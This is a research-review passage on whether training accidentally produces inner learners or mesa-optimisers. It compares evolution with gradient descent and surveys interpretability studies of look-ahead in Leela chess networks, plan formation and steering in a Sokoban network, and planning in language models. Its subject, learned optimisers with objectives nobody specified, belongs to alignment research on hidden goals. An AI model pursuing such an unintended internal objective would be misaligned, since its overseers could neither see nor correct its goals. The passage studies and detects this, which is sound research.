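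In-context learning doesn't fit Byrnes's argument well, because gradient descent produced it without anyone writing it. Byrnes treats GPT-3, an early large language model, as a partial exception, but doubts that it can keep expanding its knowledge without further training, if only because its context is finite. A language model involves three levels: engineers, gradient descent, and any learning that happens as the model runs. Accidental search would be on the third level, so Shah's way of matching the parts is the relevant one for what training produces by accident, even if Pope's is better for predicting how fast AI will progress.

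"Speed" can mean the number of inner steps between outer updates, the information gained per update, or whether inner gains carry over from one update to the next. Evolution was extreme in all three, and AI training differs from it by a different amount in each.

### How many inner steps fit between updates

Pope's figure for a human generation is 1.2 billion. The simplest counterpart for a language model is the number of tokens it processes in one sequence, since each token is new evidence it can learn from in context.

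Leading companies rarely publish these lengths, but two open reports give them. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the pretraining of its largest Llama 3 model. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes attempts at a task, called episodes, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek let a model called R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per episode in the last part of its training.

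| Process | Inner step | Steps before the outer loop acts | Shortfall against a human generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human generation | Brain update | 1.2 billion | None |
| Llama 3 pretraining sequence | Token read | 8,192 | 150,000 times |
| R1-Zero episode | Token written | Up to 65,536 | 18,000 times |

Longer episodes move training closer to evolution's position, but by this count an agent trained on episodes of 10 million tokens would still fall short by a factor of 120. The count is rough because nobody knows how comparable a brain update and a token are.

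Counting successive steps gives a different result. A transformer in pretraining processes all the tokens of a sequence in parallel, and information only moves up through the layers. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, so an inner learner that improves its answer once per layer, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, can make at most 126 improvements, however long the sequence is. A model that writes text feeds each new token back into its first layer. R1-Zero has 61 layers, so 65,536 tokens allow a chain of about 4 million steps, although only the written tokens carry information from the top layer back to the first. Long episodes therefore allow far more successive steps than pretraining, and algorithms that have to build on their own intermediate results gain the most from this.

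### How much each update learns

If half the animals in a population survive to reproduce, whether a particular animal does so can provide at most one bit of information about its genes, and that bit takes a lifetime to arrive. Breeders face a similar wait. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeders have to hope for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every training example.

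In pretraining, every token is a prediction target. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each target can provide up to 17 bits of information, and a full sequence up to about 140,000 bits. The real figure is much lower because most text is fairly predictable, but it is still far more than the information evolution got from one organism's life.

A reward that only marks the final answer right or wrong provides at most one bit per episode. If the episode is 65,536 tokens long, the outer loop is much more like evolution, because it gets a single signal after a long stretch of activity. The gradient still assigns a change to every weight, but it contains little information about which tokens made the answer right or wrong.

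Byrnes's essay adds that if an inner learner had to build its understanding of the world from nothing in every episode, an episode might last weeks or months. The outer loop would then receive perhaps dozens of bits of feedback over the whole project, which is enough to tune a few settings in an algorithm that people designed but not to invent a new one. Sparse feedback therefore makes an inner learner both more useful and harder to find. Current reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem by starting from a pretrained model, which already knows a great deal and can learn in context.

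### What survives

When a sequence ends, a language model loses whatever it learned in context, much as an animal's learning disappears at death. So under Shah's version of the comparison, language models have the wasteful structure that Pope said AI training lacks, though they lose thousands of steps each time instead of a billion.

One large difference between training and evolution is that the text a model learns from in context also updates its weights, so the weights can retain a lesson after it is lost from the context. Animals cannot pass what they learn into their genes this way. An agent that saves notes for later copies of itself would have a second way to retain what it learns, one closer to human culture.

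### Whether gradient descent presses less for generality

A post on the forum LessWrong compares how the two processes test a change. Gradient descent calculates which weight changes would help on each training example and averages them over a batch, whereas evolution tests a mutation over an organism's whole life. The post's author estimates that a neuron in the human cortex fires about 240 million times during a person's 50 reproductive years, while a language model's neuron fires once per training example. The author concludes that evolution selects much more strongly for general-purpose algorithms than gradient descent does.

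The second number is wrong if a training example is a sequence, because a transformer uses the same neurons at every token. Llama 3 uses each neuron 8,192 times per sequence. Even that understates the pressure, which depends on how many uses one update averages over. Late in pretraining, the largest Llama 3 model was trained on batches of 16 million tokens, a fifteenth of the 240 million.

Averaging also favours generality directly. Suppose each of 1,000 examples in a batch pushes the weights one unit in a shared direction that helps with all of them, and ten units in a private direction that helps only with that example. The average keeps the full shared unit but shrinks each private push to 0.01 units. Private pushes can add up if the same examples keep returning, which is one way networks memorise. Even so, this arithmetic contradicts the claim that gradient updates serve single examples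 and therefore barely favour general methods.

The author later conceded that gradient descent might build algorithms with several interdependent parts that evolution couldn't reach. A gradient step changes many weights at once, whereas a mutation changes one thing, and that change has to be useful on its own to spread.

This concession goes too far. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight alone. Suppose an output depends on a × b, and both a and b are zero. Changing only one does nothing, so the gradient is zero for both, even though raising both together would help. Random starting weights are rarely exactly zero, but the signal can still be very weak, as it was for the networks that had to discover a whole graph search at once. Commenters added that a single mutation can have many effects.

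A related post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI will probably kill everyone. It argues that evolution can produce loops more easily than gradient descent can. Genes and neurons are lasting physical objects that act repeatedly, so one mutation can introduce a process that repeats for a lifetime. A transformer's forward pass has no loops, and gradient descent has no obvious way to coordinate the separate layers needed to imitate one. The author at first thought that experiments by von Oswald and colleagues had refuted this, but later decided that they had not, because they used simplified transformers on very particular problems. The argument is reasonable for a single forward pass, but it is much weaker for a model that writes text, because such a model reuses all its layers at every token.

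### Learning before the next update

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, suggested two reasons why reinforcement learning might produce a model that learns internally. Rewards may be so sparse that the outer loop learns very little, and an inner learner can give itself more frequent feedback. Or the outer loop's learning rate may be too slow or too rigid, and an inner learner can adjust faster. Demski thought the second reason more likely.

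Another participant in that discussion added that the outer loop can only update the model after the model has acted. Suppose an agent faces two slot machines, and the one that pays better is chosen at random in each episode. No amount of training can store the answer in the weights, so a good agent has to try both machines in each episode and then stay with the better one. This argument is stronger than Shah's because it would hold even if gradient descent were extremely fast.

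The argument's conclusion is also modest. A sceptic in the same discussion compared the slot-machine agent to a program that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is. Both respond to what they observe, and the slot-machine agent just needs a memory as well. An agent can adapt within an episode by following a fixed rule such as "try each machine five times, then pick the winner", without searching over plans.

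Pope's critics also argued from the gap between updates. One commenter said that in-context learning is already much faster than gradient descent, so an inner optimiser could outpace its training without a billion steps. Pope replied that the two speeds are probably within a factor of ten and that the two methods suit different purposes. For instance, examples in a prompt can get a pure language model to classify images, but only very badly, while further training can turn it into a capable image model.

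The commenter also thought Pope was wrong to require an inner optimiser that runs entirely unchecked. An inner optimiser might only need to act before the next update arrives, or to influence what the updates do. Pope answered that evolution had no way to monitor a human life and intervene, while developers can supervise a running model as often as they like. Developers can do this during training, but they usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. Everything the model does in use then happens between updates, so any correction has to come from something other than gradient descent.

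### When learning evolves

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the choice between inherited and learned behaviour. Each organism had a brain with 20 switches, and only one combination of settings was useful. Getting 19 switches right was no better than getting none right, so if genes fixed every switch, evolution would have to find that combination by chance among 2²⁰, or about a million.

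Hinton and Nowlan let each gene fix its switch on, fix it off or leave it open. The organism then had 1,000 tries at setting its open switches at random, and the sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it was likely to have. An organism with ten switches fixed correctly and ten open has 1,024 possible combinations, so it succeeds about 62% of the time, compared with about 86% for one with eleven fixed correctly. Each correct gene now helps a little, so evolution can approach the solution gradually instead of having to find it all at once by chance.

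In the simulation, wrong settings soon vanished from the population. But many switches stayed open, because inheriting the last few settings gave little benefit to organisms that already learned quickly.

Hinton and Nowlan's problem is similar to the all-or-nothing graph tasks on which gradient descent fails, and their simulation shows how trial and error within a lifetime can make such a problem solvable. But they built in the learning mechanism, so their organisms never had to evolve it. The result explains why learning is useful to a slow outer loop, but not how an outer loop would come to produce learning.

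In *Learning not to learn* (2020), Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler trained agents that could end up either learning or following a fixed rule. In one of their tasks, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option that gives no reward and a risky one whose average reward differs from one lifetime to the next. That average is usually negative but sometimes positive. Lange and Sprekeler worked out the best strategy mathematically and trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. When lifetimes were short or rewards varied little, the best strategy was never to try the risky option. When lifetimes were longer or rewards varied more, it was to explore first and then decide.

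A simplified version shows where the boundary comes from. Suppose the risky option's payoff is constant within a life but varies across lives, following a bell curve with an average of −1. Trying the option once reveals its payoff and loses 1 on average. After that, the agent keeps choosing the option only if the payoff is positive.

| Spread of payoffs across lives (standard deviation) | Average gain on each later turn | Shortest life in which trying it pays |
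|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 237 turns |
| 1 | 0.083 | 14 turns |
| 2 | 0.396 | 4 turns |

Lange and Sprekeler also concluded that a fixed rule can be best even where adapting would be very valuable, if learning takes so long that too little of the agent's life remains to benefit from it.

In this calculation, whether learning is the best strategy depends on how long a life lasts and how much lives differ. The outer loop's speed affects only how soon it finds that strategy. Longer episodes are therefore a better reason than slow gradient descent to expect inner learning, provided that the episodes contain something useful to learn.

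### In-context learning that fades

If the outer loop keeps running in a world that stays the same, it can eventually build in what the inner learner would otherwise have to learn. Byrnes's essay gives the example of a model that reads a textbook and then answers questions on it. The model can succeed by learning from the book during the episode or by already knowing its contents, and the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from learning.

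*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) reports an example of this. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Every input contained eight labelled images and a ninth without a label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class also had its own label, which stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead.

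The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In the first, they randomly relabelled the two classes in the context as 0 and 1, which made memorised labels useless. In the second, they left the correct class out of the context, which made copying useless.

In-context learning appeared first. Earlier researchers using this set-up had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the ability peaked, so they saw no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The network gradually lost its ability to use the context and got better at recalling labels from its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

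How long the ability lasted depended on the data and the network:

- More classes made the decline gentler. With 256,000 image-label pairs in total, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 classes of 160.
- A moderate skew, in which a few classes are common and many are rare, delayed both the peak and the decline. With an extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared.
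- Wider networks lost the ability more slowly, while extra depth made no consistent difference.
- A penalty on large weights seemed to remove the decline altogether over the lengths of training they tried, though too strong a penalty brought it back.

The last result suggests that the in-context method needs smaller weights than memorising labels. This agrees with the idea that pressure for compactness favours computing answers at run time. Singh and colleagues suspected that the two methods compete for space in the network. Wider networks have more space, and a penalty applied only to the parts that tend to store facts also helped in-context learning to last.

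A follow-up by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the change inside a two-layer transformer given two labelled images per input. The strategy that took over was a hybrid. The network had memorized each image's label, but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, whether or not it was next to the right image.

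The researchers swapped labels to track how much the network relied on context and how much on memory. If training had paired image X with 24 and image Y with 25, they showed X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for X's label. A network that uses the context answers 25, and one that relies on memory answers 24. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the answers shifted from context-based to memory-based.

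The two strategies also shared the network's second layer, which copies a label to the output and hardly changed during the transition. The first layer stopped passing information from each image to the label after it, and the network began to pick labels from memory. Singh and colleagues found that the slow growth of the hybrid strategy had helped in-context learning to appear, by building the shared second layer. So a run-time method can emerge partly as a by-product of the stored one that later replaces it.

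In-context learning persisted when the context contained the same image as the question, instead of another drawing of the same character. This fits a guess in the earlier paper that attention matches similar images imperfectly, leaving a small error that memorising can remove. Memorising has no such advantage when the match is exact.

Singh and colleagues suggested that the many rare items and skewed distribution of language might explain why nobody had yet documented the same decline in large language models. Their tasks also made the decline possible by keeping every label fixed. Weights can't store the answer to a problem if it changes each time, such as which slot machine pays better today or how to get through a maze the model has never seen. Stored answers should therefore be less likely to replace a planner that handles new goals in new surroundings than the learners in these experiments.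 They could still replace a planner that keeps facing the same problems.

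## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, are good places to look for accidental planning because players keep reaching positions that a network has never seen. Researchers have examined one network for each game in unusual detail. The chess network chooses each move in a single forward pass and learned by imitating a built-in search. The Sokoban network has a memory that lasts from move to move and learned from rewards alone. Both networks represent future moves and rely on those representations. It is harder to establish whether they also compare options, which search requires.

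### The chess network and its puzzles

The chess network is Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves at the squares where those moves start and end.

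To test this, they needed positions that simple rules would get wrong. They took 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move, and discarded any that a tiny version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for inside it. That left 22,500 puzzles.

These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela receives only the starting position, so any trace of the rook's move to h4 must come from its own calculation.

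### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues first patched one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. They measured the effect on the best move in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds Leela gave the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares that played no part in the first move, the third move or the alteration, patching even the most influential one lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

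The second experiment concerned attention heads, which determine which squares pass information to which. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. A forward pass uses about 1.5 million numbers to control how much information passes between squares, and just one of them controls this route in this head. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

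Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In "rook heads", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a rook could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the square where the third move would land, which should hide that move's consequences. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

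Finally, a probe trained to find the third move's landing square from Leela's internal activity and the first move's landing square was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

The probe's 92% accuracy applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the best line is nearly forced. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The interventions had weaker effects in the rest. But the interventions and the probe identify the same squares, so it is unlikely that the probe merely found something correlated with the future move. Leela therefore looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions.

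### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how the same network looks further ahead. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, had a weak effect and seemed to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The layer-12 head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth when the squares form a similar pattern. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances instead of learning a separate rule for each.

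The mechanism isn't fully general, however. The layer-12 head matters most in positions that lead to checkmate, while a different head matters more in other positions. In some kinds of puzzle, no single head has much effect.

Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if Leela rates each first move by what it leads to and then compares the two. This result is the best evidence that Leela searches.

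The evidence is not conclusive. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz also found no significant direct role for the opponent's replies when they landed on squares not shared with other moves, although a probe could find information about them. This matters because minimax depends on the opponent's replies as much as on the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues noticed the same gap and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

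A newer Leela network also seems to handle candidate moves separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's layers down into thousands of simpler units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the squares a bishop can reach. For each of the network's two highest-rated moves in a position, the paper lists the 100 features with the most influence. The two lists typically shared about 13 features, or about 3 when the network strongly favoured one move.

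This is compatible with the network weighing several options in parallel, but its design is part of the explanation. The network scores each move using that move's own two squares, so even a network that used only heuristics would probably process different moves somewhat separately.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

Look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. These moves get better with depth. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the one that stopped after layer 10 was rated about 1,080, compared with 2,268 for the full network. But in many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first and the final output didn't.

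Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The third move's landing square and the single number in layer 12 still had unusually large effects. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. So Leela had looked ahead along the winning line but then played a different move.

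The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually preferred a quiet move. The moves favoured by the late layers suggest that these layers give more weight to the safety of Leela's own king and to the opponent's threats than the earlier layers do. To test whether this preference was responsible for the forgotten puzzles, the researchers steered the network by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, chosen to reduce the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. Adding the pattern at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

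On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. With steering, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from a general push towards aggressive moves, which tend to work in puzzles, and not from recovering a solution that Leela had already found. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe play can override look-ahead.

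Lin and colleagues tested the newer network on a position where White's queen could give checkmate at once. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a pawn capture. When they deleted the feature that registers White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the low initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defence.

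These results make it harder to describe a network as using either "search" or "heuristics". Leela has both, and they can push its output toward different moves. A network can therefore look ahead without the result controlling its output, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it failed to look ahead.

### Learning from a search

Leela is a weak example of accidental look-ahead because it learned from the results of a tree search. The search examines each training position and counts how often it visits each legal move, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. If the search spends 700 of 1,000 visits on a knight move, for example, the network should give that move a probability of 70%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

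Look-ahead inside the layers still counts as something that training found, because nobody specified how they should make this prediction. But every training example contained the result of looking ahead, which pushes training toward look-ahead much more strongly than a record of wins and losses does. Sandmann and colleagues checked what this target would have been for the forgotten puzzles and found that, on average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The preference for safe play therefore doesn't match the training target in these positions. It is probably a habit that works in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it fails.

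In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to play chess without a search, by predicting the value of each legal move. The largest reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

The network runs no explicit search when it plays, but it learned entirely from values produced by Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search. Stockfish evaluated 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about a twentieth of a second per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) therefore describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

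Jenner and colleagues point out that this network resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally, though its rating alone can't show that it does.

### Sokoban without a planner

The Sokoban network comes closer to a true accident. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible. When the board can be any size, Sokoban is among the hardest problems a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

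In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network by trial and error, using rewards, on small Sokoban levels with four boxes. They gave it no planner and no model of the game to predict the effect of each move. In a later replication, the reward was +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

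The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board, and these carry over to the next run and the next move. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

This general-purpose design did better than networks with planning built into their structure:

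| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers with memory | None | 80% | 99% |
| Large ResNet (many layers, no memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future steps | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Spreads values across a map | 12% | 56% |

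These results come from levels that the networks had not been trained on. A computer generated the levels at random, so a network couldn't do well by memorising which move goes with which board. Even a single level with 30 open squares and four boxes has 712,530 positions, because the boxes can be arranged in 27,405 ways and the player can then be on any of the 26 remaining squares. Moving one wall can change which of these positions are solvable.

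Sokoban resembles the random mazes that Vendrov allowed as an exception to the argument that search wastes computation. Stored rules, such as never pushing a box into a corner without a target, can still help, but they don't determine which box should go to which target. Working that out requires some looking ahead.

The network's designers hoped that planning would emerge, so its success did not entirely surprise them. They also chose a structure that suits the game, since paths on a grid extend one square at a time. But they did not specify a planning algorithm or use search to supply the right answers.

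### How the network stores a plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, such as whether the network did better with extra time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside the network. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them in choosing its actions.

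Researchers trained two kinds of probe on the network's activity at a single square. One predicts whether the player will later step onto that square and from which direction, and the other predicts whether a box will leave it and which way. Both worked far better than probes that received only the picture of the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows across the whole board.

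Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own copy of the network and found that it plans far ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy.

The team later found that it could read the plan without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will move right. Other channels encode the other directions or the player's own path. Parts of the plan appear in 59 channels. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel stores the later move until the earlier one is over.

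### Growing, pruning and choosing paths

Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change as the network ran and saw paths growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Working from both ends is faster because if each round adds one square at each end, a ten-square path takes five rounds instead of ten.

The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned an infeasible direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to.

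Taufeeque and colleagues traced this behaviour to the weights in their 2025 paper. The weights form small patterns called kernels, which the network applies at every square:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels detect boxes and targets and mark the first few squares of a path, leading away from a box or back from a target.
2. **Extending.** Others copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones turn a corner, so paths run straight where they can.
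3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels that extend a path carry these back along it and erase the part that led nowhere.
4. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete on a square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

In one test level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction, went straight on and eventually hit a wall. A negative signal then travelled back from the wall and weakened that branch, and the other branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the network's values at the wall to be positive, the path was not erased, and the network's final plan ran through the wall.

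This takes far less computation than trying complete plans one after another, because the same few kernels work on the whole board in parallel and a bad path disappears without the network starting again.

### Changing the plan from outside

If the stored plan guides the player, changing it should change what the player does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. At every step, they erased the short route from the network's activity and marked the start of the long one. The player took the long route in up to 98.8% of levels. In levels with two routes for a box, the box took the long one in up to 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded in 28% and 4% of cases, respectively, at the same layer.

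Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version in 2024, using ordinary difficult levels. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the network moved it in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. In 2025, they edited the box channels directly and succeeded 86.3% of the time.

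AI systems have since reproduced part of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents the trained network and the research question, but no access to the web. On average the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings that Bush and colleagues reported, but they did not find that plans grow from both ends. This is only a weak independent check, because the underlying models' training data may have included the original paper.

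### Whether this counts as search

The Sokoban network clearly plans, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They could not find several plans in the network at once, or any number that represented how good a plan was. The benefit of extra time also did not follow the number of positions that the search algorithm A* would have to examine.

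Their 2025 results weaken that conclusion. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active in the network at first, then one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. They now describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, with an internal planning process and a learned standard of value.

This seems right if search is defined broadly, because the network has competing options and selects between them in a way that depends on whether a path leads from a box to a target. But the options are mostly fragments of paths, and the network never seems to score complete plans.

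It is also debatable whether the network explicitly represents its objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions score higher. The network tends to choose shorter paths, but it doesn't store a preference for them. The numbers in its path channels don't record a path's length, and a shorter path wins because it connects first. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

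### Memory and time to think

Leela starts afresh in every position and chooses a move in 15 layers. The Sokoban network has nine layers of calculation per move, but it keeps the results, so after ten moves its plan may have gone through 90 layers. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

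A network with memory can also improve its plan before acting. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave the network 45 more layers of calculation. The plan they read from the network became steadily more accurate during that time. In the 2024 experiments, six such steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, and levels with long solutions benefited most. Without the extra time, the network sometimes pushed the first box onto a target too early and blocked the rest of the level.

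Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved at different points in training. Extra time began to help reliably only once they could read a clear plan with the probes. This supports the idea that the network uses the time to improve that plan.

The network also learned, without anyone designing this behavior, to delay irreversible pushes while it plans, which can be worth the lost reward. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a circle and returns to where it was, which loses reward and appears to achieve nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they added an option to stand still for a smaller penalty and trained the network with it, the network replaced some of its circling steps with standing still. The total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed the same.

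Planning doesn't strictly require memory, however. The ResNet in the table has no memory and still solved 96% of the levels, and both research teams found signs of a plan inside networks of that kind. Guez and colleagues also tried replacing three layers that run three times with nine different layers. That version learned more slowly at first but eventually performed about as well.

The main advantage of repetition is probably that the network can use one rule for paths of any length. The theorems on depth and look-ahead describe limits on a single forward pass, and those limits don't apply in the same way to a network that can run more passes before acting.

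The planning depths of the two networks, fifty steps in Sokoban and seven moves in chess, are hard to compare. Many of the Sokoban steps are just walking, and the game has no opponent. A chess position also changes sharply with every capture, while most of a Sokoban board stays the same from one step to the next.

### Larger boards and different goals

A planner that has learned a general rule should work outside its training conditions. Bush and colleagues saw the Sokoban network form plans in several kinds of levels unlike those it was trained on: levels with extra boxes and targets, levels where walls appeared or disappeared, and even levels with no player on the board.

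The network can also handle larger boards if one part is replaced. The part that turns the plan into a move accepts only the 10-by-10 grid used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues swapped its roughly 800,000 weights for a probe that has 135. The rest of the network could then solve a level of 13 by 17 squares.

On very long paths, the plan tends to fade before it is complete. For example, the network failed on a winding 16-by-16-square level, but it solved that level and similar ones up to 25 by 25 when the researchers strengthened the kernels that extend paths by a factor of 1.2. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, which has 16 times the area of the training boards. The rule therefore works well beyond the training conditions with only the signal strength adjusted.

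The network is retargetable in a narrow sense, because it will take boxes to any squares marked as targets. But it has no input for specifying a different goal, such as keeping boxes away from the targets or trapping the player. The goal of joining boxes to targets is built into the kernels that start and extend the paths.

Leela is even less flexible, because every game of chess has the same goal and the network has no input for specifying a different one. Steering can make its play more or less cautious, but that changes how it pursues that goal, not the goal itself. Cruz suggested testing the same network on chess with slightly different rules.

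Some evidence suggests that chess networks can handle unusual positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studies a transformer that plays without search and can produce a move for any arrangement of the board. The paper argues that the network can recombine what it has learned in positions unlike those in its training data. This generality is useful, but handling a new position is much easier than accepting a new goal.

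Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another network of the same type, which learned a simplified version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban experiments are far from a test of this, because training used 900,000 layouts but only one kind of goal, so it didn't reward the ability to plan for other goals.

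## Hidden planning in language models

Several research teams have found language models that choose a word before they reach it, and some of these models also adjust the words in between to fit it. They do this even though planning seems to offer little benefit in pretraining, where a model predicts the next token of an existing text and its prediction doesn't change how the text continues. The Sokoban network, in contrast, learned by playing, so a single bad push could make it fail the level.

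### Why next-word prediction might reward planning

Some words depend on later ones. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on the noun that follows it. If an article comes next, the best prediction adds up the probabilities of all the nouns that take "an":

P("an") = sum of P(noun) over nouns that begin with a vowel sound

Suppose the noun has a 70% chance of being "accountant", a 20% chance of being "bookkeeper" and a 10% chance of being "cashier". The model should then give "an" a probability of 70%, and if the text continues with "an", the loss is 0.36. English uses "a" far more often than "an", so a model that ignored the noun might give "an" only 15%, for a loss of 1.90. Training on next words therefore rewards a model for predicting the noun before it outputs the article.

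Pretraining doesn't reward planning very much. A model can predict most words well without knowing what comes after them. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict the noun, so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, citing Bachmann and Nagarajan, that this weakens the pressure to plan. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning, where a model that has written "a" has to continue from it.

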